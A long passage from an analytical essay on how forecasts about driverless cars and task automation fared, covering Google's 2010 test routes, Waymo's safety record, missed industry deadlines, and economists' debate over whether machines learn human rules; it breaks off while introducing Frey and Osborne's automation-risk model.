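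The 1,000 miles without intervention are better evidence. They covered ten difficult routes of 100 miles each, set by Google's founders, according to *In the driver's seat* (2020) by Waymo, the company that the Google project became. Some accounts from 2010 instead describe a single trip. The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. According to an article quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a single touch of the wheel or brakes disqualified an attempt. One of the last routes crossed San Francisco Bay several times, went through Oakland and Berkeley, and wound through streets in Tiburon so narrow that the team folded in the mirrors. The car very likely had to turn left across traffic many times on that route.

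The team could try again after a failure, though. If takeovers happen at random, once every $m$ miles on average, the chance of completing a 100-mile route without one is

$$P = e^{-100/m}$$

A car that needed help every 50 miles would succeed on about 14% of attempts, so with enough attempts it could complete all ten routes. The challenge showed that the software could handle every situation on those roads at least once, which is enough to support the argument about capability, but it didn't measure how often the software would fail on an ordinary day.

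VisLab, a laboratory at the University of Parma, was running a very different test at the same time. Between July and October 2010, its electric vans travelled more than 13,000 km from Italy to Shanghai. Much of the route had no maps available, and it included Moscow traffic, Siberian snow and potholed Chinese roads. *VIAC*, by Bertozzi, Bombini and colleagues, reports 8,244 km driven in autonomous mode, at an average of 38 km/h. Two vans usually drove at once, so that total probably counts some stretches twice.

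People made many of the decisions on the trip that became known as a driverless journey to China. *VIAC Expedition Toward Autonomous Mobility*, by Bertozzi, Broggi and colleagues, explains that the first van always had people in it. It drove itself where there was nothing to decide, as on a highway, and its operators took control whenever somebody had to choose where to go. It radioed its position to the second van, which followed with nobody driving and used its own sensors to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. The trip was an impressive test of sensors on bad roads, but it is much weaker evidence against Levy and Murnane than Google's routes, because a person in the first van was available to make exactly the kind of judgement they were writing about.

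### How the car turns left

A car like Google's handles the left turn very differently from a person. A human driver has to judge how big and how far away things are, while the car measures this with its main sensor, a lidar. The lidar spins on the roof, sending out pulses of laser light and calculating distances from the time the light takes to return. According to *Google's Self-Driving Cars*, a 2013 account in Popular Science, it has 64 beams and takes more than a million measurements a second, accurate to about 11 cm.

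The car also carries a map that Google made earlier by driving the same streets with a person at the wheel. The map includes the width of the intersection, the height of the curb and the exact position of each traffic light, according to Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016). The software works out where the car is by matching the laser measurements to the map. It also uses the map to work out where to look for the traffic light in the camera picture. The map is most useful for identifying scenery, which is anything that appears both on the map and in the laser measurements. Storefronts, billboards and trees made up a good part of the "wall of images" in Levy and Murnane's passage, and the software can discard nearly all of them before it analyzes the traffic.

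The remaining laser points come mostly from things that move. The software groups nearby points into objects and matches each object with its position a fraction of a second earlier, which gives its speed and direction. It can then predict where the object will be over the next few seconds. The simplest prediction is that an oncoming car will keep the same speed and direction.

Choosing a gap is then a matter of arithmetic. If an oncoming car is at distance $d$ and travelling at speed $v$, it will arrive in $d/v$ seconds. The turn is safe if

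$$\frac{d}{v} > t_{\text{turn}} + t_{\text{margin}}$$

Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds and the engineers want a 2-second margin, so the driverless car needs a gap of 7 seconds. An oncoming car 60 metres away at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) will arrive in 4 seconds, so the driverless car waits. If the next car is 180 metres away at the same speed, it will be 8 seconds away when the first one passes, and the driverless car can turn then. The software repeats the calculation constantly because the oncoming driver may speed up, brake or turn.

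The arithmetic is easy, but it relies on accurate tracking of other cars. *Leave the Driving to It* (American Scientist, 2011) describes an example from the preparations for the Urban Challenge. A car built at MIT stopped at an intersection to let another car go first. Sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of the other car. When the signal came back, the software treated that car as a new arrival, gave the MIT car priority, and started forward. The other car also started forward, and they nearly collided. The priority rule was correct and the software applied it correctly, but the tracking error had given it the wrong order of arrival. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, because people don't expect cars to vanish and reappear.

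The traffic policeman in Levy and Murnane's passage doesn't fit this scheme. He isn't on the map, and measuring his distance and speed doesn't reveal what his raised hand means.

Google was secretive about its software, so any account of which parts were hand-written and which were learned is partly guesswork. Engineers can write rules for traffic law, the geometry of a turn and comparing gaps in traffic, and in cars of this period they generally did. Learning from examples was most useful for recognition, such as deciding whether a cluster of laser points is a cyclist or a mailbox. The remaining problems also seem to have been in recognition. The typical errors in *Popular Science*'s account are mistaking a parked truck for a small building and a mailbox for a child.

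Engineers could build driverless cars without working out the rules a human driver follows. The cars measured things that a person would estimate, used a map to look up things that a person would recognise, and relied on machine learning for some of the rest. Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody could state the rules a driver follows.

### The book and the car

The comparison that Brynjolfsson and McAfee made famous in *Race Against the Machine* is a very good story, with one book, one car and only six years between them. A columnist who read about it in their next book, *The Second Machine Age*, admitted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* that ten years earlier safe driving in a crowded city would have been on the columnist's own list of things computers couldn't do. The columnist rightly took Google's car as a reason to revise ideas about what machines can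 do, and said explicitly that it was not a sign that such cars would soon be on the roads.

Comparing only 2004 with 2010 makes progress look more sudden than it was. It leaves out the lane changes near Paris in 1994, the robots that shared streets with human drivers in 2007, and the two people in each Google car.

The cars showed that the skill could be put into software. Levy and Murnane were right about 2004, but their advice to schools assumed that the difficulty would last. It lasted three years if the Urban Challenge counts as the end of it, or six if Google's ten routes do. In 2013 they pointed to the cars' prebuilt maps, but this is a weak excuse because Google only recorded the roads as they were, whereas the engineers in San Diego had changed the road to suit the cars.

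The cars did not show that a computer could replace a driver. In an article quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, Thrun estimated that the car could drive itself about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake. *Popular Science* gives 36,000 miles between mistakes serious enough to need the driver. That is several years of driving for one commuter, but at Thrun's rate a thousand taxis each covering 50,000 miles a year would make about a thousand major mistakes a year, even if they stayed on freeways. American drivers had an accident of some kind about once every 500,000 miles. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of the software's mistakes would not have ended in a crash, but Thrun called the risk too high to accept.

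City streets were harder still. In 2013, three years after the announcement, *Popular Science* followed the commute of Anthony Levandowski, the project's business lead. The software drove on the freeway, but Google's rules required Levandowski to drive on residential and surface streets himself. The lidar alone cost $75,000 to $85,000, more than the car and the rest of the system combined, so even flawless software would not have made the car a cheap substitute for a driver.

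If Levy and Murnane's claim was that computers would not readily take over drivers' work before about 2014, it held up. Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reports that Thrun put deployment more than eight years away, in late 2018 at the earliest, so he would have expected the claim to hold. About four million Americans were driving for a living in 2011, by *American Scientist*'s count, and Google's test cars needed two people in the front seats, while a taxi needs only a driver.

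## Why did predictions made after 2010 err in the other direction?

Thrun's guess in 2010 that driverless cars were more than eight years from deployment was one of the better forecasts of the decade. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Most of the well-known forecasts after 2010 gave earlier dates, and many came from people who ran the companies building the cars.

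### Deadlines that passed

An article in The New York Review of Books reported several of these forecasts in November 2016, when hopes were near their peak. Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews others in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He has worked in robotics since the 1970s and has long been sceptical of such promises.

| Who, when and where | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
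| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012, at the signing of California's self-driving law | Ordinary people will be able to experience the cars | 2017 | Depends on whether a safety driver is allowed |
| Morgan Stanley, 2013, investment report | Cars have complete autonomous capability | 2018–2022 | Only in limited areas |
| Morgan Stanley, same report | Autonomous cars have 100% of the market | 2026 | Missed |
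| Nissan, 2013, company announcement | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson of Google, 2015, TED talk | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | About 2019 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016, company announcement | Fully autonomous cars in a ride service, in high volume | 2021 | Missed |
| Baidu, 2016, reported in The New York Review of Books | Autonomous cars for sale | 2018 | Missed |
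| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016, press call | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025, reported by Brooks | 500 taxis in Austin, and service in six more cities | End of 2025 | Missed |

Brin's forecast is the hardest to judge. In September 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in Pittsburgh in self-driving cars, with someone behind the wheel in case of trouble. If those rides count, the forecast came true a year before its deadline, but if the car has to arrive empty, the deadline was about three years too early.

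Morgan Stanley's report made a decent forecast of capability, if a car that can drive itself only around certain suburbs counts, but its forecast of deployment was wrong by a factor of thousands. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so Waymo's driverless total is less than a hundredth of one percent of a single year's driving.

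Brooks points out that "self-driving car" used to mean a family car that anyone could buy and send anywhere, and now usually means a taxi that a company runs in a mapped area. Waymo's taxis therefore don't make Nissan's and Baidu's predictions correct, because those were about cars for sale.

Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. He chose the list himself and doesn't accept a car as self-driving if it can call on remote staff, so his count is about as strict as possible. The executives were also competing with one another, and a company whose rival had promised 2020 could hardly promise 2035, so the eighteen misses aren't independent evidence. Still, only a very lenient standard would make the record a good one.

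### The cautious forecasters

Urmson was more careful in March 2016, a year after the TED talk. He told an audience in Austin that the newspapers said the technology was maybe three years away or maybe thirty, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both". He expected it to appear first in places with good weather and easy roads, then spread to harder places as confidence grew. A range of three to thirty years is hard to miss, so he deserves more credit for predicting the order of events than the timing. Phoenix, which is sunny and has wide streets, came first and still accounts for about a third of Waymo's driverless miles. None of the cities in Waymo's safety data gets much snow.

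Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalled that he was reacting to hype, including the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his entries on cars give the earliest year he thought something could happen. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day. Such services would not reach ten major cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. He did not expect a service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032.

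A forecast that something won't happen before a given date is easier to get right than a deadline, because it holds even if the event never happens. A forecaster can build a perfect record by choosing very late dates. Brooks's ten-city date is impressive because it was close to the actual one. He counted Waymo in five cities at the end of 2025, and TechSpot counted eleven in July 2026.

The 2032 date was much less accurate. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years ahead of his date. He does not count this as a miss, because the cars sometimes need remote help and Waymo, not the passenger, often picks the exact stopping place. That is a fair account of what he meant in 2018, when companies were promising cars that needed no help at all. But most passengers would say they already have the service he did not expect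 until 2032.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his definition to include services with remote operators and declared the 50-city prediction safe eighteen months before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold in a year. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo was in 14 cities by 2 September. Growing from 14 to 50 by the end of 2027 still looks very unlikely, though Waymo is closer than Brooks expected.

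### Levy's forecast about trucks

Frank Levy wrote about automated driving again fourteen years after the book. In *Computers and populism*, Levy (2018) examined three technologies aimed at blue-collar and clerical work, including the autonomous long-distance truck. He estimated that the jobs lost to each would be "modest but visible" over the next five to seven years, a period ending between 2023 and 2025.

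His view of truck driving had changed since 2004, when he used turning a truck across traffic as his example of a task among the hardest to automate. A chart in Russell Sage Foundation's *Which Jobs Will be Affected By Automation Over the Next 5–7 Years?*, a summary of the 2018 paper, lists transportation jobs among the occupations with a lot of routine content, which makes them potentially vulnerable to automation. It lists janitors and home health aides among the safer occupations.

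"Modest" was right, but "visible" was probably too strong. The company Aurora began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with only a few trucks, too few for any job losses to show up in statistics for an occupation of about two million people.

Levy still did far better than the forecasts that worried people at the time. Karen Levy, a different author, collects several in *RoboTruckers*, a 2021 draft book chapter. Goldman Sachs expected trucking to lose about 300,000 jobs a year. The International Transport Forum thought demand for drivers in America and Europe might fall by 50% to 70% by 2030. A 2016 White House report said automation would threaten or substantially alter 1.3 to 1.7 million truck-driving jobs, but gave no date. Viscelli was more restrained in *Driverless*. He estimated that automation would put up to 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk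 and perhaps create even more in local driving and delivery, though these would be worse jobs.

Many people expected self-driving trucks to arrive before self-driving taxis, because highways are simpler than city streets and a series of truck demonstrations had succeeded. In 2016 a self-driving truck carried 50,000 cans of Budweiser 120 miles across Colorado. It had a safety driver, and *RoboTruckers* adds that four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks went along. A freight company cannot send nine vehicles with every load. Even if a truck could handle the highway perfectly, somebody would still have to do the driver's other work, such as inspecting the truck twice a day, securing the load and waiting for a free bay at the warehouse.

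### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest driverless service in the United States. It reached its first million miles without a driver in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). About a third of its 271 million driverless miles came in the first half of 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion in late October, and Waymo has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

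The best figures on use come from California, where companies must report to the state's utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to return them at the end of July, and ridership dipped over the summer. The cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles without a passenger.

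According to Brooks, three groups of people help the cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. When a car can't determine what to do, remote operators look through its cameras and give it an instruction, such as to ignore a signal that has lost power, but they don't steer. Gig workers go to the car to fix small problems, and earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

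Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars needed remote help every few miles. The California data point to a much lower rate. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. Both could be true if cars often get help without stopping. Even at the lower rate, a car that drives 200 miles a day would stop for remote help about once a day.

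This arrangement works well as long as the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer, a problem that testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service.

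Other American services are much smaller. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla opened a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. That October, Musk said there would be 500 cars by December. A month later he said the fleet would double, which would have meant about 60. In mid-2026 Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as having a person either inside or following in another car. By that description, Tesla's service was closer to Google's 2010 tests than to Waymo's service.

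### Why a good demonstration says little about safety

To run a service without safety drivers, a company needs to know how often the car will fail, which Google's ten routes did not measure. The failures that matter most are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles cars would have to drive to measure the failure rate through road testing alone.

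Suppose a car is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With $p$ for the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A death-free record is convincing only if a car this deadly would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. Kalra and Paddock used the usual standard of 95% confidence, so the chance of such luck must be 5% or less. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

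$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p} = \frac{2.996}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because a fatal crash makes even a safe car's record less convincing. The requirement also depends on the death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Those rates lower the 275 million to between 214 and 272 million.

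Google's 140,000 miles are very few compared with these numbers. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have had a 98.5% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why progress seemed to slow down after a fast start. If a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, engineers can find ten mistakes in 10,000 miles of driving. Once it makes one only every 100,000 miles, they need a million miles to find ten more. Simulation reduces the cost, but engineers can simulate only the situations they have thought of or met on the road. Anyone who assumed from the early improvement that the rest would take about as long was likely to predict too early a date.

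The law never required RAND's figure of 275 million miles, and Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver long before reaching it. The company relied on simulations, reconstructions of fatal crashes and records of less serious collisions. RAND's calculation therefore better explains why forecasters misread the demonstrations than why the service opened in 2020 rather than 2018.

### How safe the cars have turned out to be

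Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury crashes can show clearly, and sooner, whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The best independent comparison so far is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

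The main difficulty in comparing automated cars with human drivers was counting the same kinds of crashes for both. Companies with automated cars must report minor bumps, while people often don't report theirs. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and kept the 22% that they judged a human driver would probably have reported to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, who drove 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

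The researchers could easily have misjudged which crashes to keep, but probably not by enough to change the result. The two rates would be about equal only if the researchers had missed two reportable Waymo crashes for every one they counted. The differences between cities are more worrying. ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists Waymo's rate as 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's Austin service opened only in 2025, so the Austin figure probably reflects few miles and few crashes.

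Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 81% fewer crashes when counting only crashes with injuries. Waymo calculates 82% from a much larger set of miles. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to allow for unreported injury crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over 271 million miles, while its cars had about 182. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the numbers are about 58 and 3.

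Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, which include those caused by a badly judged left turn across traffic. Waymo had 15 of these collisions, while human drivers would have had 404. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis, at 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in this group. The cars have outperformed human drivers most in roughly the situation that Levy and Murnane chose to show how hard driving is.

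Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car on the road, but that explains very little of the difference in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

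These comparisons cover only the conditions in which Waymo has driven a lot. Its published figures exclude freeways, where it has too few miles, and include hardly any driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that all the driving was on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they reflect average performance over the past few years, not that of the current version. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths, so it does not publish one separately. Waymo's total mileage is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but RAND's number applies only to a record with no deaths and to the national mix of roads.

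### Other causes of the delay

People often blame two accidents for the slow arrival of driverless cars, but one of them can't explain much of the delay in Arizona, where it happened. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian there, and the state barred the company from further tests. The director of a consumer group, quoted in *RoboTruckers*, said the crash had set back confidence in the technology by "years if not decades". It certainly hurt Uber, which sold its self-driving unit in 2020. But Waymo opened its driverless service in Arizona that same year, only two and a half years after the death.

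The second accident involved Cruise, a General Motors company that was Waymo's competitor in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim for some distance. Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that events had validated the sceptics. That judgement has not held up, since Waymo kept operating and was in 14 cities less than three years later. The accident removed one of the two leading companies and presumably slowed the spread of driverless taxis, but it came too late to explain any of the missed deadlines for 2017 to 2021.

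Regulation mattered more in some places than in others. California must approve each large expansion, and it approved one for Waymo in August 2026. Brooks says Tesla could not get permits in any of the six extra cities it had promised for 2025. In Arizona, where the rules were light, the first service still did not start until 2020, which suggests that the technology was the main obstacle in the early years. The rules may matter more for trucks, since the federal safety regulations fill about 600 pages and are written throughout for trucks with drivers.

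Public hostility has hindered driverless cars less than some people expected. In an essay written at the height of the excitement about them, Brooks pointed out that drivers and pedestrians constantly settle who goes first with a look or a wave. He feared that driverless cars would have to drive so cautiously that they might sit at a busy crossing for hours, and that people would come to despise them. The cars have caused traffic jams and drawn complaints in San Francisco, but Californians still take about 51,000 rides in them a day.

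Cost probably explains more about the pace since 2020. Removing the driver saves a wage, but the company then has to pay for sensors, maps, depots, remote staff and miles driven without a passenger. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand to new cities in 2025, while Brooks puts its revenue at about $350 million a year. Even a company whose cars drive well has to be able to afford to run a thousand of them at a loss. All three companies that have run truly driverless taxis in the United States were backed by a very large corporation, and one of those corporations gave up.

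The forecasters were still partly to blame, because they often gained from predicting early dates. MIT STS's *Jobless Future?* says that anyone who believed Musk and others would have expected to be reading or sleeping on the way to work by 2018. Brooks argues that the prospect of a car that would soon earn money as a taxi persuaded many Tesla buyers to pay in advance for its self-driving software. Optimism also attracted investors. *RoboTruckers* reports that they put about $5 billion into self-driving companies in the second quarter of 2018, more than in the previous four years combined. A company that had correctly predicted a small service in one suburb in 2020 might well have raised nothing.

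Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo has had similar reasons to exaggerate and has kept its recent promises. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. For 2026 it promised five more cities, and by September it had added nine. Waymo was predicting, about a year ahead, how quickly it could bring a service it already ran to more cities, while the earlier forecasters were guessing how long it would take to build something that did not yet exist.

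## Why did the economists' test of what can be automated fail?

Driving was one of several tasks that economists called hard to automate because nobody could write down the rules for them. Susskind calls this idea the ALM hypothesis, after Autor, Levy and Murnane, and lists other tasks it was applied to. In 2003 Autor and colleagues said computers would make people more productive at legal writing and medical diagnosis without replacing them. Autor and the economist David Dorn added waiting tables to the list in 2013, and Autor added recognising a bird from a glimpse in 2015.

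| Task | Named as hard | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal writing | 2003 | Draft contracts and briefs | Check the draft and answer for it |
| Medical diagnosis | 2003 | Beat general doctors on written cases | Examine and treat patients |
| Waiting at table | 2013 | Take orders and payments | Bring the food and deal with complaints |
| Recognising a bird | 2015 | Name the species from a photograph | Get the photograph |

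Some of Susskind's counterexamples are weaker than they look. The American restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying the same year Autor and Dorn called waiters' work hard to automate. But a tablet has none of a waiter's skills. Customers type in their own orders, much as bank customers work the cash machine themselves. The bird identification app came out within months of Autor's claim, but it works from a photograph, whereas a birdwatcher may have only a second to identify a moving bird.

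Susskind cited the use of document automation by most big law firms as his evidence on legal writing. Those systems mostly filled in templates from the answers to a questionnaire. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this kind of rule-following in their 2003 paper, noting in a footnote that computers could take over the routine parts of a mostly nonroutine task. Language models are a much better counterexample, because they can draft a brief from a plain description of the case, though they sometimes invent precedents, and courts have fined lawyers for filing drafts that contain them.

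### Diagnosis and expert thinking

The strongest evidence is on medical diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its system MAI-DxO, which starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diseases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and general physicians 36.1%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

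Most of this ability came from the underlying language model, a general-purpose program built without hand-written rules for diagnosis. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the cases right. Microsoft's additions raised that by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case.

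The physicians worked alone, while hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which pooled 83 studies in 2025, found that AI performed about as well as non-expert doctors but 15.8 percentage points worse than experts. Those studies mostly tested GPT-4, an older model, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed, but Microsoft's comparison doesn't show whether it has.

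The emergency cases also contain errors. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of them and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed cases have errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would score well below 100%. The exchanges were also simulated in writing, and the software could make up an answer when a patient's file didn't have one. Microsoft plans a trial with real patients at a Boston hospital, where the system will work alongside ordinary care.

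The 2003 paper was therefore wrong about computers' ability to diagnose, but hospitals still intend to use the technology as the paper predicted, to assist doctors rather than replace them.

The study is also relevant to "expert thinking", or solving new problems, one of the two skills that Levy and Murnane thought computers could not replicate. The journal's cases are a fair test because doctors publish them for their difficulty. According to the 2003 paper, few programs could "draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments". Language models now do all of these, and METR's measurements of programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours also support this conclusion. Expert thinking does not seem safe from automation.

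The result for complex communication, the other skill, is less clear. In 2003 Autor and colleagues quoted Patrick Winston's remark that idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences defeated language programs, which is no longer true. But Levy and Murnane were also thinking of a salesperson who watches the customer's face and adjusts, and a written simulation of a medical consultation doesn't test that.

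### Did machines learn our rules or find their own?

Economists have given two explanations of why the test failed. In one of them, Autor keeps most of the original theory. He wrote in a 2014 passage, quoted by Susskind, that machines learn from human examples, "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". If he is right, people who can read a badly written 7 are following rules they can't state, and machines learn those rules from labelled examples.

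Susskind replies that many machines follow rules unlike any that people use. If so, people's inability to explain a skill never limited what could be automated, because a machine doesn't need to use their method. This matters for forecasting because a machine that only extracts human rules should struggle to do much better than the people it learned from, while one that finds its own rules doesn't have that limit.

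Susskind's first example is a Stanford program that learned from 129,450 images and identified skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists. He argues there is "no reason to think" its rules must resemble a doctor's. That is true, but it doesn't show that the rules differ. Researchers have since studied how similar programs work, with mixed results.

*What evidence does deep learning model use to classify Skin Lesions?* (2018) marked the parts of each image that most affected a classifier's answer and showed them to two dermatologists. For melanoma, these parts included blue-white veils and dark patches, which dermatologists also use as signs. This favours Autor's view. But *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a test in which ink marks on nearby skin made a classifier rate harmless moles as more suspicious. This was probably because doctors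 use ink to mark the skin around moles that worry them, so the classifier had learned to associate the ink with suspicious moles without learning what made the doctors suspicious.

Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes a more thorough audit, led by Alex DeGrave at the University of Washington. For each of five classifiers, the researchers used an image generator to alter pictures until the classifier's output changed, then asked dermatologists how the pictures differed. The evidence indicated that the classifiers relied on patterns of pigment, as doctors do, but also on the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

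AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, is a better example for Susskind, and its design makes it possible to see where the human rules end. One neural network learned from about 30 million moves by expert players to estimate how likely a person would be to play each move. Another learned, from games the program played against itself, to predict who would win from a given position. When AlphaGo searched ahead, it gave each possible move $a$ a score of roughly

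$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

where $P(a)$ is the estimated chance that a human expert would play the move, $N(a)$ is how often the search has already tried it, $Q(a)$ is how well it has turned out so far, and $c$ is a constant. The search tries the move with the highest score, updates the numbers and repeats. At first, human habit has a large influence. As $N(a)$ grows, the second term shrinks and the results of the search take over.

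In March 2016, on move 37 of the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would have advised against it. The web page *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* reports that AlphaGo's network trained on human games put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. A move rated at 30% would have started with a bonus 3,000 times as large in AlphaGo's search. Move 37 must therefore have had a very high estimated value to be chosen, as the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains.

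AlphaGo learned the human convention, as Autor's account predicts, and then overrode it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, leaves little doubt that a program can learn Go without inferring players' tacit rules, because it learned from three days of games against itself and used no human games.

Learned driving is closer to the skin classifiers. ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's steering program, learned by copying a human driver. On one drive it swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He later told the journal *Nature* that ALVINN had been following the grass beside the road, and the bridge had no grass. People also use the edge of the road, but they can find it without grass, so ALVINN had reproduced the driver's behaviour using a cruder rule.

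Susskind is right about the main point, because none of these programs needed anyone to explain the skill, and some of their rules clearly weren't human ones. Autor's account still describes much of what they learned. Neither covers the restaurant tablets, where a company changed the task to remove the difficult part. A footnote in the 2003 paper comes close to this point by citing Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility.

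Susskind's alternative theory is less useful to a forecaster than his criticism. He proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, and says the set of such tasks changes over time. No result could refute this theory, because any task that machines start doing can be called routinisable and the rest not routinisable yet.

The examples suggest asking a more specific question, whether a computer would have something to learn from. The skin classifier had a large set of labelled cases, ALVINN had a driver to copy, and AlphaGo Zero had a rule for deciding who had won. A forecaster in 2004 could at least have asked whether anyone was likely to collect enough recordings of driving, rather than whether drivers could explain how they drove.

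### Frey and Osborne's replacement

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, tried to build a test that didn't depend on whether a task was routine. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, became famous for its estimate, reported in *RoboTruckers*, that about 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within roughly 20 years.

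They began with 702 occupations and a government database describing the work in each. At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers went through 70 of the occupations and marked each one as automatable or not, given the technology of the time and enough data. Frey and Osborne then picked out three bottlenecks, which were things they expected machines to keep finding difficult:

- perception and manipulation, such as working with the fingers in a cramped space
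- creative intelligence, such as coming up with original ideas
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people

Nine ratings in the database measured how much of these each occupation needed. A statistical classifier learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels, and then gave a probability to every occupation. In simplified form, it calculated a score $f$ from an occupation's ratings and converted it with

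$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

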